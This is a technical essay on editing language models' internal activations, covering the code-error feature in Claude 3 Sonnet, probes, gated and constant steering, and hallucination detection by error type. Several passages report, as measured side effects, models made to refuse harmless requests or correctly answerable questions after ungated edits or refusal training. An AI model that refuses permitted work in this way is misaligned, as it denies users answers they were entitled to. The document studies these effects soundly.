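# Editing what a language model recognizes versus changing the property it recognizes

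## A property, the model's recognition of it, and the model's response

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. While it runs, it computes long lists of numbers, and some of those numbers track facts about the text, such as whether code contains a bug, a name is unfamiliar, or a statement is false. Researchers can read these numbers and can also overwrite them while the model runs, without retraining it. Many hope that overwriting them will reduce bugs, fabrications and falsehoods. The usual tools are probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, which *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) lists among the field's actionable methods.

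*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example of such an edit. The researchers, at Anthropic, broke down the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model, into about a million separate signals, which they call features. They found one that responds to mistakes in code.

### The code error feature

The feature was active almost continuously when Sonnet read a short Python function in which the variable `right` was misspelled as `rihgt`. It responded to the same typo in C and Scheme, but not to "turn rihgt" in English street directions, so it does not detect typos in general. It also responded to division by zero and to a function call that passed minus one as the number of times to repeat a word. In a larger collection of text, it was active on array overflows, attempts to add a string to a number, and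 writes to a null pointer.

These observations show only that the feature responds to bugs. To test whether it also influences what Sonnet writes, the researchers held the feature at a chosen value and had Sonnet continue a transcript of an interactive Python session. In the transcript, someone defines `add(left, right)` and then calls `add(1, 2)`.

They gave Sonnet a transcript containing a correct function and raised the feature to three times its highest value in their data. Sonnet continued with an error message, a `TypeError` for adding two integers. Python can add integers, and the correct continuation was 3.

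Then they misspelled `right` as `rihgt` in the function. Without any edit, Sonnet continued with the `NameError` that Python would report. When they lowered the feature to minus five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote 3, the result the function would have returned without the misspelling.

Finally, they kept the misspelled function and the lowered feature, and ended the transcript with `>>>`, Python's prompt for the next line of input. Sonnet now wrote the function again, with `right` spelled correctly.

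The edits that produced the false error message and the false 3 did not change the programs. If run, the correct function would still give 3 and the misspelled one would still crash. Lowering the feature replaced an accurate prediction with a wrong one. A transcript normally continues with Python's output after a function call, but with code after `>>>`. Lowering the feature therefore changed the predicted output when the prompt ended with the function call, and changed the program when the prompt ended with the extra `>>>`.

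To rewrite the code, Sonnet also needed the variable's correct spelling, which lowering the error signal did not supply. That spelling was available one line higher, in the function's definition. The same edit would not have led Sonnet to correct a bug it could not repair.

Templeton and colleagues say the rewriting is "somewhat delicate" and depends on details of the prompt, though they take the fact that it happens at all as a sign of a deep connection between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs. They did not establish that the feature covers every kind of code error, and they suspect that many features represent different kinds. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) fairly describes their steering experiments as qualitative. Three hand-built transcripts can show that an effect exists, but measuring its success rate takes experiments on many programs.

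### Telling the three apart

The phrase "the model's bugs" conflates three things in the example. A property is the fact one wants to change, such as a program failing its tests, and is judged from outside the model. Recognition means that the model's internal state distinguishes cases with the property from cases without it. The response is what the model does, such as predicting an output, issuing a warning, or writing new code.

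| Edit | Property | Recognition signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature raised, correct function | Function still works | High, with no bug present | An error message for an error that does not exist |
| Feature lowered, misspelled function | Function still crashes | Low, with a bug present | The output of a working function |
| Feature lowered, misspelled function, extra `>>>` | Old function still crashes; the new one has the right spelling | Low, with a bug present | A corrected function |

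In an unedited model, the property, the model's recognition of it, and the model's response form a chain. The code has a bug, the model's internal state registers it, and the model acts on what it has registered. If the model responds by writing new code, only an external test can settle whether that code has bugs. The chain can break at any point. The model may process a faulty program with no internal difference from a sound one. It may also register the bug and carry on regardless, or attempt a repair and get it wrong. An edit to the code error feature changes the model's recognition, and it can affect whether code has bugs only through what the model writes next.

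Some philosophers require more than recognition in this sense before they say that a model represents something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023. One is that the system must use the information for the task at hand. Another is that the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. The 2025 paper does not defend the requirement about misrepresentation. The requirement that matters for editing is use, because an internal difference that nothing later in the model uses would still count as recognition, but editing it would not change the response.

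### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has its own list of numbers, typically several thousand long. This list is the token's activation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for editing models from the inside, describe the main channel between layers, the residual stream, as a running sum:

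activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token separately. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, a researcher can add to it too. Later layers then process that addition together with everything earlier layers have added.

An activation of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Similarly, an activation of several thousand numbers is an arrow in a space with several thousand dimensions, and such an arrow is called a direction. Much of this research relies on the idea that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions, which Templeton and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis. A related idea, superposition, is that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving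 them directions that are almost perpendicular to each other.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that activations have only two numbers, that the direction for "code error" is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and that a buggy program yields the activation (2, 1). To project the activation onto the direction, multiply the matching numbers and add up:

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

This is the program's score along the direction. Now add three times the direction to the activation:

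(2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

The new score is 3.8 × 0.6 + 3.4 × 0.8 = 5.0, which is 3 more than before. Removing the direction instead means subtracting the original activation's component along it, 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). This leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. Both edits leave the component perpendicular to the direction unchanged.

A correct program with the activation (1, −0.5) has a score of 0.2. Adding three times the direction to both programs' activations raises this score to 3.2 but leaves the gap of 1.8 between the buggy and the correct program unchanged. Removing the direction sets both scores to 0, so the two programs no longer differ along it.

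### Probes and how to grade them

A researcher first has to find the direction, and one way is to train a probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines a probe as a classifier that predicts a concept from another model's hidden activations. The researcher collects labeled examples, such as programs that pass and programs that fail, runs them through the model, records the activations and fits the classifier. A linear classifier amounts to a direction plus a cutoff.

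Different methods give different directions from the same examples. The simplest is the mean difference, the average activation of the failing programs minus that of the passing ones. The Fisher discriminant, a standard statistical method for telling two groups apart, also accounts for how much the activations vary within each group. Suppose the groups differ by 1 on each of two numbers that vary independently, with a within-group variance of 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The mean difference is (1, 1). The Fisher discriminant divides each difference by the corresponding variance and gives (0.25, 1), with less weight on the first number because it is noisier and so less reliable. The two directions are about 31 degrees apart.

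A common measure of any such detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random case with the property above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three buggy programs score 2.0, 1.4 and 0.3, and three correct ones score 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1. There are nine ways to pair a buggy program with a correct one, and the buggy program scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

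The AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks programs. Using the detector also requires a cutoff, and choosing one means trading missed bugs against false alarms. At a cutoff of 1.0, the detector flags two of the three buggy programs and no correct ones, so its recall is two thirds and its false-alarm rate is zero. At 0.25, it flags all three buggy programs but also a third of the correct ones.

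A high probe score is weak evidence that the model uses the signal. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so they recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions should then test.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe finds only what its maker has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small separate network that learns to take activations apart and put them together again, under a penalty that keeps most of its parts switched off at any moment. The encoder half computes a value for each feature, and the decoder half rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

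feature value = max(0, encoder weights · activation + constant)

rebuilt activation = constant + sum of (feature value × feature direction)

The dot is the multiply-and-add operation from the worked example. A feature thus has one set of weights for reading the activation and a separate direction for writing to it, and the two can differ. Researchers work out afterwards what a feature represents, mainly by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

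Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. The code error feature comes from the smallest. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the originals. A model can also hold information for which the autoencoder has no dedicated feature. For example, Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest autoencoder.

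Even a feature with a clear meaning can fail to activate on text that it should respond to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, then counted how often the feature responded. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that scored high on interpretability, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, people judged 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its genuine examples, against 83 percent for further genuine examples, so the quality of the texts does not explain the failures. One known cause is that a narrower feature activates instead, as when an "algebra" feature responds to algebra and a "math"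 feature does not. The fact that a code error feature is inactive is therefore weak evidence that the model has missed the bug.

### Steering and ablation

Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, or setting a feature to a chosen value. Zhang and colleagues write the additive form as z + αv, where z is the activation, v the direction and α the strength. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value.

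To steer Sonnet, Anthropic's researchers split each activation into the part that the autoencoder could rebuild and a remainder. At every token position, they set the chosen feature to a fixed value in the rebuilt part, left the remainder unchanged, and passed the sum to the later layers. Interesting results typically required values outside the range a feature takes on ordinary inputs. The researchers suspect this is because related features normally rise together, whereas the experiment changes only one. Values around a hundred times the maximum produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

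Lowering the code error feature to minus five times its maximum put it well outside its range, because the encoder formula cannot yield a number below zero for any input. An ablation would have stopped at zero. Sonnet's response at minus five shows the effect of a strong push away from "error", which may differ from what the model would do if it had not recognized the bug.

### A good detector can be a poor control

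Several results suggest that the best direction for detecting a property may not be the best one for steering with it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a graded series of directions running from a version of the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference. They tested each as a detector and as a steering direction in three models from different families, keeping the side effect on unrelated text equal so that no direction could do better just by being applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detector was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

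For some behaviors, the detection direction nearly coincides with the control direction, while for others the two point very different ways. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an angle near 0 degrees for output format and about 83 degrees for hallucination. The cosine of 83 degrees is 0.12, so moving the activation ten units along the direction that detects hallucination moves it only 1.2 units along the direction that controls it.

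Autoencoder features show a similar separation between recognition and response. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in two Gemma 2 models on how closely they follow the input and on how strongly they promote matching words in the output. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature responded reliably to the word "primary", but when the researchers turned it up far enough, the model just repeated "school". Another had an input score of zero, but when it was turned up to the right strength, the model produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Choosing features by their output score made steering two to three times as effective. Both scores count particular words, so they would be a poor measure of something as abstract as a code error.

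The code error feature is a favorable example because it both responds to bugs and changes what Sonnet writes. Templeton and colleagues also built a direction for code errors from the mean difference between one or two examples each of text with and without them, but found no strength at which it usefully steered Sonnet. They note that it might have worked as well as the feature, or better, with more examples.

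An edit to a detector can affect more than the cases the model recognizes. Anthropic's edit was constant, meaning it set the feature to the same value on every token, regardless of its original value there. An engineer could instead use a gated edit, which acts only when a detector fires. When Sonnet has recognized a bug, lowering the feature removes a signal that was present. When Sonnet has missed the bug, there may be no signal to remove, but a constant edit still pushes the activation along the feature's direction. The invented `TypeError` shows that such a push can change the response even when there is no bug to recognize.

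## How many cases an edit to a detector can reach

Some kinds of edit to a detector change the model's response only in cases the model recognizes, while others also change it in cases the model doesn't recognize. One fixed vector can make a model more cautious or careful, but even when it affects unrecognized cases, it contains no information about where the bug in a particular program is or what the date in a particular answer should be.

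### Which cases each edit changes

Setting a sparse autoencoder feature to zero subtracts the feature's value times its direction from the activation. If the feature is inactive, its value is already zero, so the edit changes nothing. The strong claim holds here, except that the limit is the feature's recall, not the whole model's. If a narrower feature has activated instead, the model may still detect the bug through that feature, which this edit doesn't change.

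Removing a direction changes far more cases, nearly all of them, because an activation almost never scores exactly zero along a direction. Each activation changes by an amount equal to its score. In the earlier example with two-number activations, the edit changed the buggy program's activation by 2.0 and the correct program's by 0.2.

Constant edits change everything, and the strong claim is simply false for them, as Sonnet's invented `TypeError` showed.

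| Edit | Cases it changes | Size of the change | Does the strong claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature set to zero | Those in which the feature is active | The feature's value | Yes, up to the feature's recall |
| Direction removed | Nearly all | The case's score along the direction | No |
| Vector added behind an on-off gate | Those the detector flags | The same for every flagged case | Yes, up to the detector's recall |
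| Vector added behind a graded gate | Nearly all, unless the gate reaches zero | Grows with the detector's reading | Only roughly |
| Vector added to every case | All | The same for every case | No |
| Feature held at a fixed value | All in which it has another value | The gap between the old value and the new one | No |

Even where the strong claim holds, the edit affects every correct program that the detector flags by mistake, not only cases with the property.

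### How a gate works

Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write constant and gated edits as one formula:

edited activation = activation + strength × gate × vector

The gate is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the current activation. Fixing it at 1 gives the constant edit. A hard gate is either 0 or 1, and a graded gate can take any value between them.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built a hard gate that makes a model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It uses a condition vector, taken from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and a behavior vector, taken from the difference between refusals and compliant replies. The program measures how closely the model's activation aligns with the condition vector. If the result is on the chosen side of a threshold, the program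 adds the behavior vector at every later step. Without the gate, the behavior vector made models refuse harmless requests too.

The researchers set the gate by searching over layers, thresholds and directions of comparison (above or below the threshold), then keeping the combination with the best F1 score on labeled prompts. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that have the property. For Hermes 2 Pro, an eight-billion-parameter model, they chose layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048. Detection and control use separate vectors, so the vector used for detection does not also have to work well for control.

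A gate can also choose among several vectors. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, trained a separate probe for each of nine kinds of security flaw, using roughly 50 to 150 examples per flaw. Each kind has its own correction vector, such as the average activation of secure code minus that of vulnerable code. Before the model writes each token, the program runs every probe on the activation and adds the vectors for those that fire. It shrinks the added vectors as the code gets longer, because repeated corrections would otherwise accumulate and spoil the text. Choosing vectors this way supplies more information than a single vector because the correction depends on the kind of flaw, but it does not specify which line to change or what to write there.

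*Dr. No* (2026), a method for getting models that process images and text to decline unanswerable questions, uses a graded gate. It computes a reading from a few autoencoder features associated with abstention and centers the gate halfway between the typical readings for answerable and unanswerable questions. An optional floor keeps a small part of the edit on even when the reading is low, so the edit can reach cases the detector misses. The paper warns that the ungated version may bias the model toward refusing everything, which lowers accuracy on questions it could have answered.

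### What a fixed vector cannot supply

A constant edit can greatly change how often a model abstains from answering. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers built a vector from the difference between high- and low-confidence cases in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5 percent of questions when pushed hardest toward low confidence and on 7.0 percent when pushed hardest toward high confidence.

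Being more cautious is different from knowing the answer. Sadeghi and Becker tested this difference on 4,000 factual questions. Three models each gave one main answer and five sampled answers to every question. When none of the six answers was correct, the researchers called a wrong main answer uncertain if at most two samples repeated it and confident if at least four did. They then added the same vector, pointing toward "unknown", on every question.

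| Model | Rise in abstention on uncertain errors | Rise on confident errors | Rise on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44 points | 5 points | 7 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 points | 4 points | 3 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 points | 2 points | 1 point |

The edit acted on all these cases, but its effect depended strongly on the model's existing state, and it barely shifted confident errors. Random vectors with the same side effect on unrelated text also shifted uncertain errors more than confident ones, though far less than the "unknown" vector did. Almost any edit seems able to shift an uncertain answer.

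For some questions, the model's main answer was wrong but at least one sampled answer was correct, so the model could sometimes produce the right answer. The edit corrected 11, 3 and 3 percent of these errors in the three models, while random vectors corrected 6, 6 and 9 percent. The groups were small, between 33 and 71 questions, but there is no sign that pushing toward "unknown" helps a model retrieve the fact. Sadeghi and Becker interpret the corrections as the effect of small pushes on nearly tied answers.

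A constant edit adds the same vector whether the bug is in line 3 or line 30, so anything specific to the program must come from the rest of the activation or from the prompt. Later layers can combine the vector with that information, as they did when Sonnet corrected `rihgt`, but they can't produce a date that is in neither the prompt nor the model's weights. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) separates methods that bring in new evidence, such as search, from those that only change how a model uses what it has.

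An edit can avoid this limit if its direction varies from case to case. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models a list pairing six nouns with six action words, followed by a block of distracting text, and asked which action was paired with one of the nouns. They trained a probe to read the correct action from the activation. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, they pushed the activation from the average for the model's answer toward the average for the probe's. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average. A fixed vector toward one action would have been right only when that action was the answer.

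The edit used no answer key, but it did require a probe that could read the answer itself, not just detect that something was wrong. When the probe misread a case that the model had answered correctly, the edit could replace the right answer with a wrong one. Between 3 and 36 percent of correct answers were lost, depending on the model. With the true answer supplied as the target, the edit lost no correct answers, but in one model it still repaired only 18 percent of the errors. Even with the right target, an edit may not repair an error if it acts at a point with little influence on the output.

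### The net gain of a gated edit

Whether a gated edit is worth using depends on five numbers. The base rate is the share of all cases that have the property. Recall and the false-alarm rate describe the detector. The repair rate is the share of flagged cases with the property that the edit fixes, and the damage rate is the share of flagged cases without it that the edit breaks. For a hard gate, which leaves all other cases unchanged:

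net gain = base rate × recall × repair rate − (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × damage rate

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 300 are buggy. The detector has a recall of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The edit repairs 50 percent of the buggy programs it reaches and damages 15 percent of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy (300) | 180, of which 90 are fixed | 120, all still buggy |
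| Correct (700) | 70, of which about 10 are broken | 630, all still correct |

The net gain is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.0795, or about 80 programs out of 1,000. About 220 programs are buggy after the edit: 120 that the detector missed, 90 that it flagged but the edit failed to repair, and about 10 that the edit broke. Even with perfect repair and no damage, the 120 missed programs would remain buggy, and only better recall can reduce that number.

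The same edit can break more programs than it fixes when bugs are rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 programs were buggy, it would fix 6 and break about 15. At these rates for the detector and the edit, it fixes as many programs as it breaks when just under 5 percent are buggy. A result from a test set in which half the cases are errors is therefore weak evidence of how the edit will perform in a deployment where few are.

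The formula also shows why the threshold with the best F1 score may not be the best for editing. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall to 90 percent and false alarms to 40 percent. F1 falls from 0.65 to 0.64, but the edit now fixes 135 programs and breaks 42, for a net gain of 93 instead of about 80. F1 weights missed bugs and false alarms equally, whereas here an edit fixes a buggy program half the time and usually does no damage to a correct one.

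A constant edit amounts to setting both recall and the false-alarm rate to 100 percent. If it repaired missed bugs as often as flagged ones, it would fix 150 programs and break 105. If it repaired only 5 percent of the missed ones, it would fix 96 and still break 105, leaving fewer working programs overall. Whether recognition matters for a constant edit depends on how much the repair rates for flagged and missed bugs differ, which can't be determined from the formula.

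Gating tends to help in experiments. Sadeghi and Becker compared gated and constant versions of their edit at strengths that lost the same number of correct answers. The gated version turned more of the uncertain errors into abstentions in all three models. The rise was 29 points with the gated version and 25 with the constant one in LLaMA, 25 and 12 in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, predicted wrong answers on grade-school mathematics with an AUROC of up to 0.87. Intervening only when failure was predicted gave modest but consistent improvements over ungated interventions.

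Published repair and damage rates may use different denominators, so interpreting them requires care. Huang defines the repair rate over all initially wrong answers, flagged or not, which corresponds to recall × repair rate in the formula above. In the worked example, Huang's rate would be 30 percent, while the formula's repair rate is 50 percent. The gated medical edit in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) repaired 12.58 percent of all errors and 15.22 percent of those in which the gate fired. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the gate fired on about 83 percent of errors, so weak repair limited the edit much more than missed cases did.

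Damage figures vary in the same way. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) reports an edit to Phi-3.5-mini, a small model choosing among tools, that broke 52 correct decisions. That is 20 percent of the 264 decisions the model had made correctly, but 56 percent of the 93 that the edit reached. The lower figure would mislead anyone planning to use the same edit with a gate that fires more often. The paper also treats reaching the right answer and leaving correct decisions unchanged as separate requirements, since an edit can meet one without meeting the other.

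### Why a falling detector reading is no measure of success

In the worked example with perfect repair, the detector reads zero on every program after the edit, but the 120 buggy programs it never flagged are still buggy. It would read zero on every program whether it had perfect recall or missed nearly all the buggy ones.

A detector's reading can also fall without any repair to the model. Setting a feature to zero makes it read zero regardless of the code the model then writes. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, removed a direction associated with one class of medical reasoning errors from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, so every activation scored zero along that direction at the edited layer. A detector that read only this direction would have indicated complete success. However, on 1,273 exam questions, the edit corrected 131 answers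 and broke 177, lowering accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Removing random directions had almost no effect on average. The removed direction overlapped with whatever the model used to answer correctly.

Running the finished program through the unedited model gives a fairer reading, because the edit no longer sets the detector's value directly. This check still misses bugs that the detector cannot see. It may also miss new ones, since an edited model can write unusual code on which nobody has measured the detector's recall. Using the detector as a training reward makes these problems worse, because training can favor any change that lowers the reading. Counting the bugs requires tests outside the model, run on the programs it writes with and without the edit.

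### Could an edit prevent errors that the detector misses?

The strongest argument against tying an edit's success to recognition is that the edit may change how the model works before it makes any error. A careful programmer makes fewer mistakes of every kind, including ones they would never have noticed. If a constant vector can make a model work with similar care, the detector's recall doesn't limit how much the edit can help.

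Research on mathematics supports this possibility. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained one fixed vector per layer for Qwen2.5-7B, about 100,000 numbers in total, without changing the model's own weights. The model solved each of 500 problems several times, and training rewarded solutions that agreed with the most common answer. With the vectors then frozen, accuracy on 4,500 other problems rose from 46.3 to 70.9 percent, a net gain of about 1,100 correct answers, without any error detector.

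An earlier paper, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025), trained similar vectors using known answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 66 to 87 percent on grade-school problems, matching full retraining. At a middle layer, the words closest to the learned vector included "correctness", "precision" and "confirmation". This fits the idea of a more careful mode, but later layers may transform the vector into something else.

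These results are strong evidence against the strong claim for constant edits, but they are compatible with the weaker one, because each solution still needs steps that the vector does not contain. Sinii and colleagues assume that a vector can only amplify features a network already has. Some of the improvement may also have little to do with care. Their scoring required answers in a particular format, and the version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training went from 1 to 70 percent on the grade-school problems, probably in part because it learned that format.

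More importantly, these vectors were trained for their effect on answers, while a vector built from an error detector isn't guaranteed to have that effect. *ChainSearch* (2026) tested directions associated with correct reasoning on an artificial search task. Steering at more points changed more of the model's answers, but mainly by making more of them worse.

An engineer could test whether an edit to a code error detector makes a model more careful by having the model write each program with and without a constant edit, then running external tests on both versions. The important cases are those where the unedited program fails and the detector misses the failure. If the model passes more of these with the edit than with a random vector of equal side effect, and the gain outweighs the correct programs the edit breaks, the edit is preventing errors that the detector would not have caught. The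 comparison with a random vector is needed because some failures will disappear under any disturbance, as they did in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment.

Alternatively, the detector may have picked up the missed error, but too weakly to cross its threshold. In the previous section's example, a buggy program with a score of 0.3 fell below the cutoff of 1.0 but still scored higher than two of the three correct programs. A hard gate makes no edit for such a program, a graded gate makes a small one, and removing the direction removes whatever signal is there.

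So far, graded gates have shown no consistent advantage over hard ones. Fereidouni and colleagues tested one of each for reducing toxic text, under the same limit on lost capability. In Gemma-3 4B, 3.70 percent of outputs were toxic with the hard gate and 3.52 percent with the graded one. In Qwen-3 1.7B, the hard gate did better, with 3.56 percent toxic outputs compared with 4.06 percent for the graded one. The two methods also use different detectors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grading.

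Sorting the missed failures by detector score would help show whether the edit works because the model already recognized them weakly or because it makes the model more careful in general. If weak recognition explains the benefit, repairs should be most common just below the threshold and disappear among failures that score no higher than typical correct programs. If the edit makes the model more careful in general, it should repair some of those low-scoring failures too. Liu ran a related test on medical questions and found a correlation of −0.002 between how strongly a probe responded to a case and how much steering helped it. This is only slight evidence against the weak-recognition explanation, because steering had almost no benefit on average, which left little for the probe's reading to predict.

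## Measuring which errors the model recognizes

A detector can find nearly all errors of one kind and hardly any of another, so a single recall figure is a poor guide to which errors an edit can affect. Before editing, an engineer needs labels from outside the model and a way to sort the errors by cause. The engineer should also test the detector on kinds of error absent from its training data, because a deployed model will make some that nobody thought to label.

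### Labels from outside the model

If a model graded its own answers, it would mark the errors it doesn't recognize as correct, and the detector's recall would look better than it is. For factual questions, reference answers can supply labels from outside the model, as tests do for programs.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, taken from the public database Wikidata. The researchers checked the completions against the database and used a different model as judge where simple matching failed. Llama got 3,506 right, or 29 percent.

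The errors also have to be the model's own. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, trained some probes on a model's own errors and others on wrong answers written in advance. The probes trained on prewritten answers were always worse at detecting the model's own errors. Models also differ in what they get wrong. Of the questions that two models both knew but at least one got wrong under a changed prompt, only 10 to 36 percent caused errors in both.

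The wording of ready-made answers can also reveal which label is right. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six hallucination benchmarks and found that four of the benchmarks put both a correct and a wrong answer in the prompt. A simple comparison of wording, with no access to any model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A probe with similar scores may be picking up wording too. The comparison shows that this shortcut exists, but not that any particular probe uses it, and the shortcut works only modestly well on TruthfulQA.

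The other two benchmarks don't have this leak. On HaluBench, which covers several fields, two probes trained on labeled examples reached about 0.91, while methods that use no labels stayed near chance. On RAGTruth, where answers must stick to supplied documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Each benchmark uses one set of labels for all the tested models, so the models were apparently reading answers they had not written. An engineer who wants to edit a particular model would still have to collect that model's own errors.

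### Two kinds of wrong answer

A model typically completes "Barack Obama studied in the city of" in three steps. Early layers build up information about Obama at the tokens of his name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the detail that completes the prompt, here Chicago.

A prompt about Obama's birthplace starts the same process. Because texts often mention Obama and Chicago together, the model may extract Chicago again instead of Honolulu. This wrong answer comes from real knowledge of Obama, and the model produces it the same way it produces correct answers. With an unfamiliar name such as Brenda Johnston, early layers build up little information about the person, and the model fills in a plausible city. Cheang and colleagues call errors like Chicago associated hallucinations and errors like the invented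 city unassociated hallucinations. They use these cities only as illustrations, since their data concern relatives and dates.

An error counted as associated if blocking attention from the person's name to later tokens changed the model's predictions more than it did, on average, for correct answers. Llama made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors, and Mistral made 1,284 and 7,655.

Part of this result follows from the method, because an associated error is defined as one that depends on the name about as heavily as a correct answer does. The researchers acknowledge this and report other measurements whose results the labeling doesn't determine. Corrupting the activations at the name or at the last token also had large effects on correct answers and associated errors but smaller ones on unassociated errors. At layer 25 of Llama, the last-token activations of different prompts had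 an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, compared with 0.5 for unassociated errors. When the model adds little information about the person, the activations mostly reflect the prompt template, which is the same from case to case and therefore easy for a probe to detect.

Associated errors are more common for popular people (measured by Wikipedia page views), about whom a model has learned many associations, including misleading ones. For the least popular group, Llama answered 5 percent of prompts correctly, made associated errors on 1 percent and made unassociated errors on 94 percent. For the most popular group, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 percent. Associated errors made up about 1 percent of all errors in the first group and 29 percent in the second. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, a test on obscure ones will overstate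 the share of errors a detector can find in practice.

### Recall for each kind

Cheang and colleagues trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, tested it on 200 of each, and averaged the results over five random splits. They also tested the probability the model assigned to its answer, which can be measured without access to activations.

| Signal (AUROC) | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
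|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

At a cutoff of 0.5, the last-token probe for Llama had a recall of 87 percent and a false-alarm rate of 7.5 percent on unassociated errors. For associated errors, its recall was 60 percent and its false-alarm rate was 32 percent. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 reduced their false-alarm rate to 23 percent but also reduced their recall to 43 percent.

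Of 1,000 prompts about the most popular people, Llama would answer 520 correctly and get 140 wrong through association. At the 0.5 cutoff, the probe for associated errors would flag 84 of those errors and 167 of the correct answers. A gated edit would therefore act on about two correct answers for every associated error, so it would be worthwhile only if it did very little damage.

Pooling the two kinds of error would hide this. A detector that flagged 87 percent of unassociated errors but no associated ones would still have a recall of 73 percent over all of Llama's errors, because 84 percent of them are unassociated. Its recall would fall to about 62 percent on errors about the most popular people.

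### Errors absent from the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 prompts it had answered correctly. In tests on 200 new prompts of each kind, Llama refused 82 percent of those that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28 percent of those that had produced associated errors. It also refused 29.5 percent of the prompts it had answered correctly.

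Llama refused 56 of the prompts with associated errors and 59 of those with correct answers. The training made it refuse more often but did not teach it to distinguish the two groups. In an evaluation that included only associated errors, the 28 percent refusal rate might have looked like partial success.

Training on associated errors instead worked little better. Llama refused 33 percent of new associated errors and 23.5 percent of unassociated ones. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.69, so the activations hold some information about associated errors. This training was a single pass over 2,000 examples and may not have made full use of that information.

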